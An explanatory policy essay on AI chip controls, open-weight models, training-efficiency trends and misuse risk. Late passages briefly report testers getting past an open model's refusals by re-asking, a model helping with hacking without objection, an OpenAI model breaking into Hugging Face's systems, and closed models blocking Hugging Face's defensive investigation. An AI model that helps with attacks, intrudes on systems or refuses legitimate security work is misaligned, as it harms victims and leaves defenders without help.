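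The price of a medicine also excludes much of the difficulty that controls on it cause. Alexander, who writes as a doctor, calls the controls extremely burdensome for doctors and patients, who fill in forms, miss prescriptions and sometimes face severe shortages. He suggests that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile for regulatory annoyance. This is based on rough impressions. His own estimate was a move from the 40th percentile to the 75th, and a chip expert he consulted estimated a move from the 20th to the 95th.

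Controlled medicines are much like AI chips in the first part of the supply chain. A regulator can follow sealed boxes of either from one registered company to the next and investigate when some go missing. The comparison is weaker at the end of the chain, because the upstream rules for medicines extend to ordinary users. A pharmacy checks a prescription for each patient and records the sale in a database that doctors across the state can search. A doctor has also decided that the patient should have the medicine, and no profession makes that judgment about people who want computing power.

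Plan A might expose ordinary users too. According to the critical review, it would let governments monitor computing by tapping the optical cables in data centers, where they could read people's exchanges with AI. The plan lets some consumer services keep no record of these exchanges, but it caps the computing power for services with a full guarantee at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide, compared with 100 billion for services with no such protection. If AI takes over as much work as it does in the scenario, this monitoring would be like letting officials inspect what people do with their electricity.

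Kokotajlo replied that the alternatives would probably be worse for privacy, because fewer companies and countries would control the most capable AI. He also said the plan would still work if much more computing went to services that keep no records. If he is right, chip tracking doesn't require the intrusion, which is a choice in the plan's design. But governments could accept the inspections and drop the privacy rules, and the review found nothing in the plan to stop them.

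Alexander also argues that Washington has already adopted similar controls without much protest. The January 2026 export rule requires checks on customers and physical security, and an outside laboratory's test of a chip's performance. But those are conditions for selling certain chips to China, while Plan A would put American companies under inspection at home and give a foreign government a way to shut down their chips.

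Alexander has a stake in the argument. He wrote some of Plan A's text, though the group does not list him as an author, and he has recommended grants to organizations that develop technology for monitoring data centers.

### Where AI chips end and consumer chips begin

Chips vary by degree in their AI performance, so a rule on them has to set a threshold, whereas a rule on Xanax can cover any tablet that contains the drug's active ingredient.

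For now, rules on AI chips for data centers can leave almost all chip users unregulated. These chips usually have faster memory than other chips and circuits designed for AI work. Sastry and colleagues estimated that they made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Their share has probably grown with the AI boom. CSIS reports that the draft Chip Security Act covers only data center chips and explicitly excludes consumer hardware.

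Alexander tells anyone worried about their home computer that an H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper machine does not contain one. This test works for new equipment today, but companies will sell their old chips, and new ones keep getting cheaper. If the price of a given level of performance falls by 30% a year, what costs $40,000 now will cost about $6,700 in five years and $1,100 in ten. By then, a fixed performance limit would apply to ordinary desktop computers. Raising the limit each year would avoid this, but it would also exempt chips as powerful as those that trained earlier generations of the most capable models.

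Nvidia sells desktop processors for AI work that often come within a factor of three of its data center chips on most measures of performance. A draft treaty from November 2025, which is stricter than Plan A, leaves the definition of an AI chip to a technical body. One of the treaty's drafters expects that body to include these desktop products. The treaty would then cover some hobbyists and small laboratories.

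Manufacturers would also have a reason to design chips that fall just below any limit, as Nvidia did for the Chinese market. If regulators lowered the limit, it would cover more consumer products. They could instead regulate groups of chips, so that the rule applied to a company with 10,000 graphics cards but not to a person with one. But because graphics cards are sold through many shops, regulators would first have to find the company.

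### How much could consumer hardware do?

According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers working together. That would be hundreds of millions of devices, and he thinks not even the Chinese government could recruit them in secret. Most of these devices are slow, have little memory and connect over ordinary internet lines, so they would spend much of their time waiting for one another.

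Decentralized training links computers in different places. Alexander puts the largest successful run at about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and it used AI chips, not phones or laptops. If a frontier model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, this run took about 10²³, which 758 H100s in one data center could do in about four days. This may understate what is possible, because companies that can get time in a data center have little reason to work out how to manage without one, and strict chip controls would give them a reason.

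The estimate for phones and computers is also a poor guide to what someone could do by buying only the best consumer hardware. Suppose a graphics card in a large group does a tenth as much useful work as an H100. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would need about 325,000 cards, an order that manufacturers would notice. A run of 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the most the November 2026 export rule's limit allows in that time, would need about 7,600 cards. At $2,000 each, they would cost about $15 million, which many companies could afford. Consumer hardware is therefore a more realistic way around a low limit than around one set for the largest models.

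Plan A also considers what governments might do if production of consumer hardware were on track to roughly double. They might cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, as they did with CFCs, or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that nobody could use them to train AI. They might also combine the two, letting manufacturers sell unlimited redesigned chips but requiring permits for the rest. The higher price of ordinary chips would then encourage manufacturers to redesign them. Alexander expects production to roughly double by the mid-2030s at current growth rates, or sooner if AI speeds up the economy.

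People would not need a license for a laptop, but they might pay more for one or get one that does less. It is unclear how a manufacturer would build a chip that cannot train AI, since games and AI both rely on multiplying large grids of numbers. The manufacturer could make the chip slow at the largest calculations or limit its connections to other chips. Either change would make training more expensive but not impossible, and might also slow video editing or scientific work.

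A cap on production also addresses only one of the ways consumer hardware could become dangerous. If the number of devices doubled, the share of devices needed to train today's frontier model would fall from 5–10% to 2.5–5%. If better methods instead halved the required computing every year, the share would fall to about 0.2–0.3% after five years, with no increase in production. After ten years, a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 10²³, the scale that decentralized training has already reached.

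Plan A tries to slow this down by steering companies toward using more computing instead of finding better methods. But it also requires them to publish their research, so hidden projects could use any better methods the companies do find. Alexander accepts that such deals would become impossible once someone could train a dangerous model on a university laboratory's hardware, because any country could hide a few such machines. This is one reason the plan gives governments only a decade or two to make advanced AI safe.

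## What chip controls cannot reach once a model is trained

Limits on training affect people who build models. Someone who wants to misuse AI can use a model that a company has already built, which takes far less hardware than training one.

### What it takes to run or adapt a model

A developer trains a model once, producing a file of weights that costs almost nothing to copy. In January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train it. A cluster of 758 H100s, just over the limit in the November 2026 export rule, would take about seven months to do that much computation.

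To run the model, a computer needs enough fast memory to hold the weights:

**Memory needed = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8**

Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up about 500 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the eight chips in a typical server have 640, enough for the weights and some working space. A model with two trillion weights would need two such servers.

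Users can also fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory because the computer has to store several extra numbers for each one. At about 16 bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs 16,000 gigabytes, the combined memory of 200 H100s. Another method needs less memory because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones.

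| Task, for a model with a trillion weights | H100s needed at once | Total computing |
|---|---|---|
| Training it from scratch | hundreds or thousands, for months | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Fine-tuning every weight on 100 million tokens | about 200 | about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights on the same text | about 16 | up to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Running it | 8 | depends on use |

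The fine-tuning in this example takes about 1/300,000 of the computing used in the original training. Sixteen H100s working at a tenth of their top speed would finish it in a little over three hours. These are rough minimums, since long documents and many simultaneous users take more memory. But the last three tasks all fall well below the export rule's limit.

Smaller models need less computing power to run. Epoch AI's collection *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year. Publishing weights therefore lowers the share of risky activity that needs the controlled input, which is the second share in the reach formula.

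### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The companies with the most capable models mostly keep the weights private and let customers use the models over the internet. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed these closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones.

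In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models in hacking skills, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute tested models on 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The institute also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

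AISI regards the network test as weaker evidence because it used few networks, none with active defenders. It also warned that open models might not soon match the large improvements in the closed models of April 2026. Other tests support that caution. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. The two institutes later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag in hacking skills at 6 to 7 months.

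Suppose a chip control stops a criminal group from training a model as capable as today's best. If open-weight developers keep pace, the group can download an equally capable one in four to seven months. A chip control can lengthen this wait only by slowing those developers.

How much chip controls slow developers depends on how quickly training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a developer with half as many chips as a rival reaches the same capability about 7½ months later, and one with a tenth as many is about two years behind. If it falls to a sixth each year, the delays shrink to about 4½ and 15 months. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still developed highly competitive open-weight models.

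### How a fixed threshold loses force

Two trends make training cheaper. Better methods reduce the number of operations needed for a given capability, and better chips reduce the cost of each operation. If the number of operations falls threefold a year and the cost of each one falls 30%, the total cost is multiplied each year by:

**(1 ÷ 3) × 0.7 ≈ 0.233**

A capability that costs $100 million today would then cost $100,000 after about 4.7 years. The time depends heavily on how fast methods improve:

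| Yearly fall in computing needed | Yearly fall in total cost | Time for $100 million to become $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.4-fold | 19.4 years |
| 1.7-fold | 2.4-fold | 7.8 years |
| 2.5-fold | 3.6-fold | 5.4 years |
| 3-fold | 4.3-fold | 4.7 years |
| 6-fold | 8.6-fold | 3.2 years |

A limit written in FLOP becomes less effective as training methods improve, though not as chips get cheaper. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take less than 10²⁵, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, after about 2.1 years. After 3.4 years, 758 H100s could train a model with that capability in 90 days. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, these times drop to 1.3 and 2.1 years.

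*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) collects early evidence on both trends. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. That is a fall of about 3.2-fold a year, somewhat slower than in the threefold example once that example includes cheaper hardware.

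Estimates vary of how quickly better methods alone reduce the computing needed. In image recognition, it fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. An analysis that ran to 2022 found that it halved every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it halved about every eight months, with a margin of error of 5 to 14 months, or between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in early 2025 that the rate had reached about fourfold a year. A sixfold rate is slightly above Ho's range.

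Researchers also dispute whether small developers benefit as much as these averages suggest. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues used small models to test many of the improvements made between 2012 and 2023. Even after allowing for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain, whereas Ho's work implied about 22,000-fold. They attributed most of the difference to the switch from an older network design to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing. If they are right, small training runs have improved much more slowly than the averages suggest, and developers spending $100,000 will take longer to catch up than the table shows.

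Chip controls matter less for someone who only wants to use a small model, because a large company can train it for them. Developers can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, which is called distillation. This gives the small model abilities that its developer lacked the computing power to develop alone.

Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about a ninth to a twelfth of the estimated training compute. Epoch AI marks its compute estimate for GPT-5 as speculative, and distillation could account for part of the difference.

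A regulator could keep lowering the threshold. If training efficiency tripled each year, after 4.7 years a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 5 × 10²³ to cover the same capability. A hundred H100s could do that much computation in about five months, so the rule would apply to many universities and ordinary companies.

### Why the largest developers still get there first

Pilz and colleagues accept that cheaper training spreads capabilities to more people, which they call the access effect. But cheaper training also lets everyone train a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect. Suppose one developer spends $1 billion on training and another spends $1 million, and training costs fall at the rate in the threefold example. After 4.7 years, the smaller developer can match the larger one's first model. By then, $1 billion buys the larger developer training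 that would have cost $1 trillion at the start.

The largest developers should therefore encounter most new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Their lead may grow, because they also increase their spending, keep better methods secret and design their own chips. Regulators can supervise these few companies closely and prepare before others catch up. A company whose model can find software flaws, for example, can help others fix those flaws before criminals have a similar model. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it gave selected organizations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model for defensive work.

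However, a lead in capability protects people only if defenders can use it. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Barnett and Scher (2025) are more pessimistic, arguing in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that biological weapons appear much easier to build than to defend against. Some dangerous capabilities may also appear first in specialized models that no large developer is watching. AlphaFold, a specialized model that predicts protein shapes, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took.

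Defenders can also have less time to prepare than the lag between models suggests. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, using fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The attacks worked on six releases of the browser and cost roughly $1,000 each. In such cases, publishing a fix can give attackers the information they need.

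### How hardware limits the scale of misuse

Copying weights is nearly free, but running many copies at once takes many chips. Suppose a server with eight chips can run 50 copies of a model. Running 100,000 copies would then take 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips, an order large enough for chip sellers and data centers to notice. This limit helps against harms that depend on volume, such as fraud that requires a separate conversation with each victim. It also gives defenders an advantage if they have more chips than attackers.

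Once a model is trained, chip controls do little to prevent harms that need only a few successful attempts. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one full attempt on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for closed models. With $10,000, an attacker could make more than 200 attempts with GLM-5.2 or more than 8,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far. A company can still refuse service to an attacker who rents a model this way, but not to one who runs it on their own server.

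### The model developer as a chokepoint

A developer that keeps its weights private knows much more about misuse than a chip supplier does. It receives each request, so it can look for signs of an attack, ban users and add safeguards when it finds a weakness. It can also withdraw the model. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that policymakers overstate the long-term value of chip controls and understate the importance of these points of access.

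The US government used this chokepoint on June 12, 2026. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. The order took effect much faster than a chip control could, but it also cut off every lawful user.

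A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control over how the model is used. Users can run it on private computers that nobody monitors, and copies remain even if the developer deletes the original. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo this training easily. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got around the refusals by asking again. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objection.

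Stealing a model's weights has the same effect on safeguards as publishing them. A foreign government that steals weights might keep them for itself, which would limit the spread, but the developer cannot monitor how anyone uses the stolen copy. Supervising a few large developers therefore works only if they protect their weights well. They also have to watch for customers who ask huge numbers of questions to collect material for distillation, which can transfer some of a model's abilities without its weights.

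### Whether to restrict new open-weight models

The strongest reason to restrict open-weight releases is that nobody can reverse them. If testers discover a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer of a closed model can block it, but the developer of an open-weight model can only warn people. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, argues that attackers also adapt faster than defenders, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

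Supporters of open weights point out that closed models can hinder defenders too. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, they blocked the work, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers. Open models also let organizations keep private data in-house, and researchers can study them more thoroughly than closed ones. A letter from the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies cited a survey in which nearly half of responding founders used open-weight models in their products.

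Many participants in the debate over restricting open-weight models have money at stake. The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans* describes a July 2026 letter in which 25 technology companies, investors and foundations argued that restrictions would reduce competition and push innovation abroad. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and cloud companies such as Microsoft sell access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, lose business to cheaper Chinese models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic publicly opposes blanket bans, and OpenAI later signed the industry letter. But *New York Times* reporting, summarized in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, says OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying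 to restrict Chinese open models.

A US ban on using Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse. Law-abiding American companies would stop using them, but criminals and foreign users could still download them. The ban would also be hard to define, because an American company might have improved a Chinese model and a European company might host the result. Regulating developers before they publish the weights would be more effective, but most leading open-weight models come from China.

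China may adopt such a rule for its own reasons. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft controls on sending advanced AI technology abroad, open for comment until November 15, 2026. They would cover models that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, have at least two trillion weights, or rank in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Weights that are already public would reportedly be exempt. Kimi K2.5 used about a seventeenth of the proposed FLOP threshold, so the ranking might affect more models. The ranking would also still cover leading models if better training methods brought them below the FLOP threshold. But the ministry has promised to clear open-source technology as soon as a company files, so the rule might delay few releases.

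Other proposals would allow releases on conditions. An article in Tech Policy Press opposes a ban but would require developers to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels, whether their models are open or closed. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that leading American companies publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. In return, they could cooperate on security without violating antitrust law. No one can stop a model after its release, so an evaluation beforehand is the last chance to do so, though it would miss dangers that users discover later. A licensing system could also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building in free-speech protections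 anyway.

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander explains that Plan A, the proposed US–China agreement on AI chips, would also stop large companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Officials would not search for copies of existing models, so nobody would need to inspect home computers. He calls the ban a real loss of freedom but suggests that it might change little, because recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train and companies may not give away models that cost $10 billion.

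The plan would require companies to publish their research. This is meant to make up for the loss of open weights, since any company with enough permitted computing could then train a comparable model. The plan's designers predict that by 2035, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much computing as the leader. That distribution would protect against a single government or company controlling AI, but would not help a small laboratory that wants to run a model privately and cannot afford to train one. Alexander also worries that a government could adopt the ban without the publication requirement.
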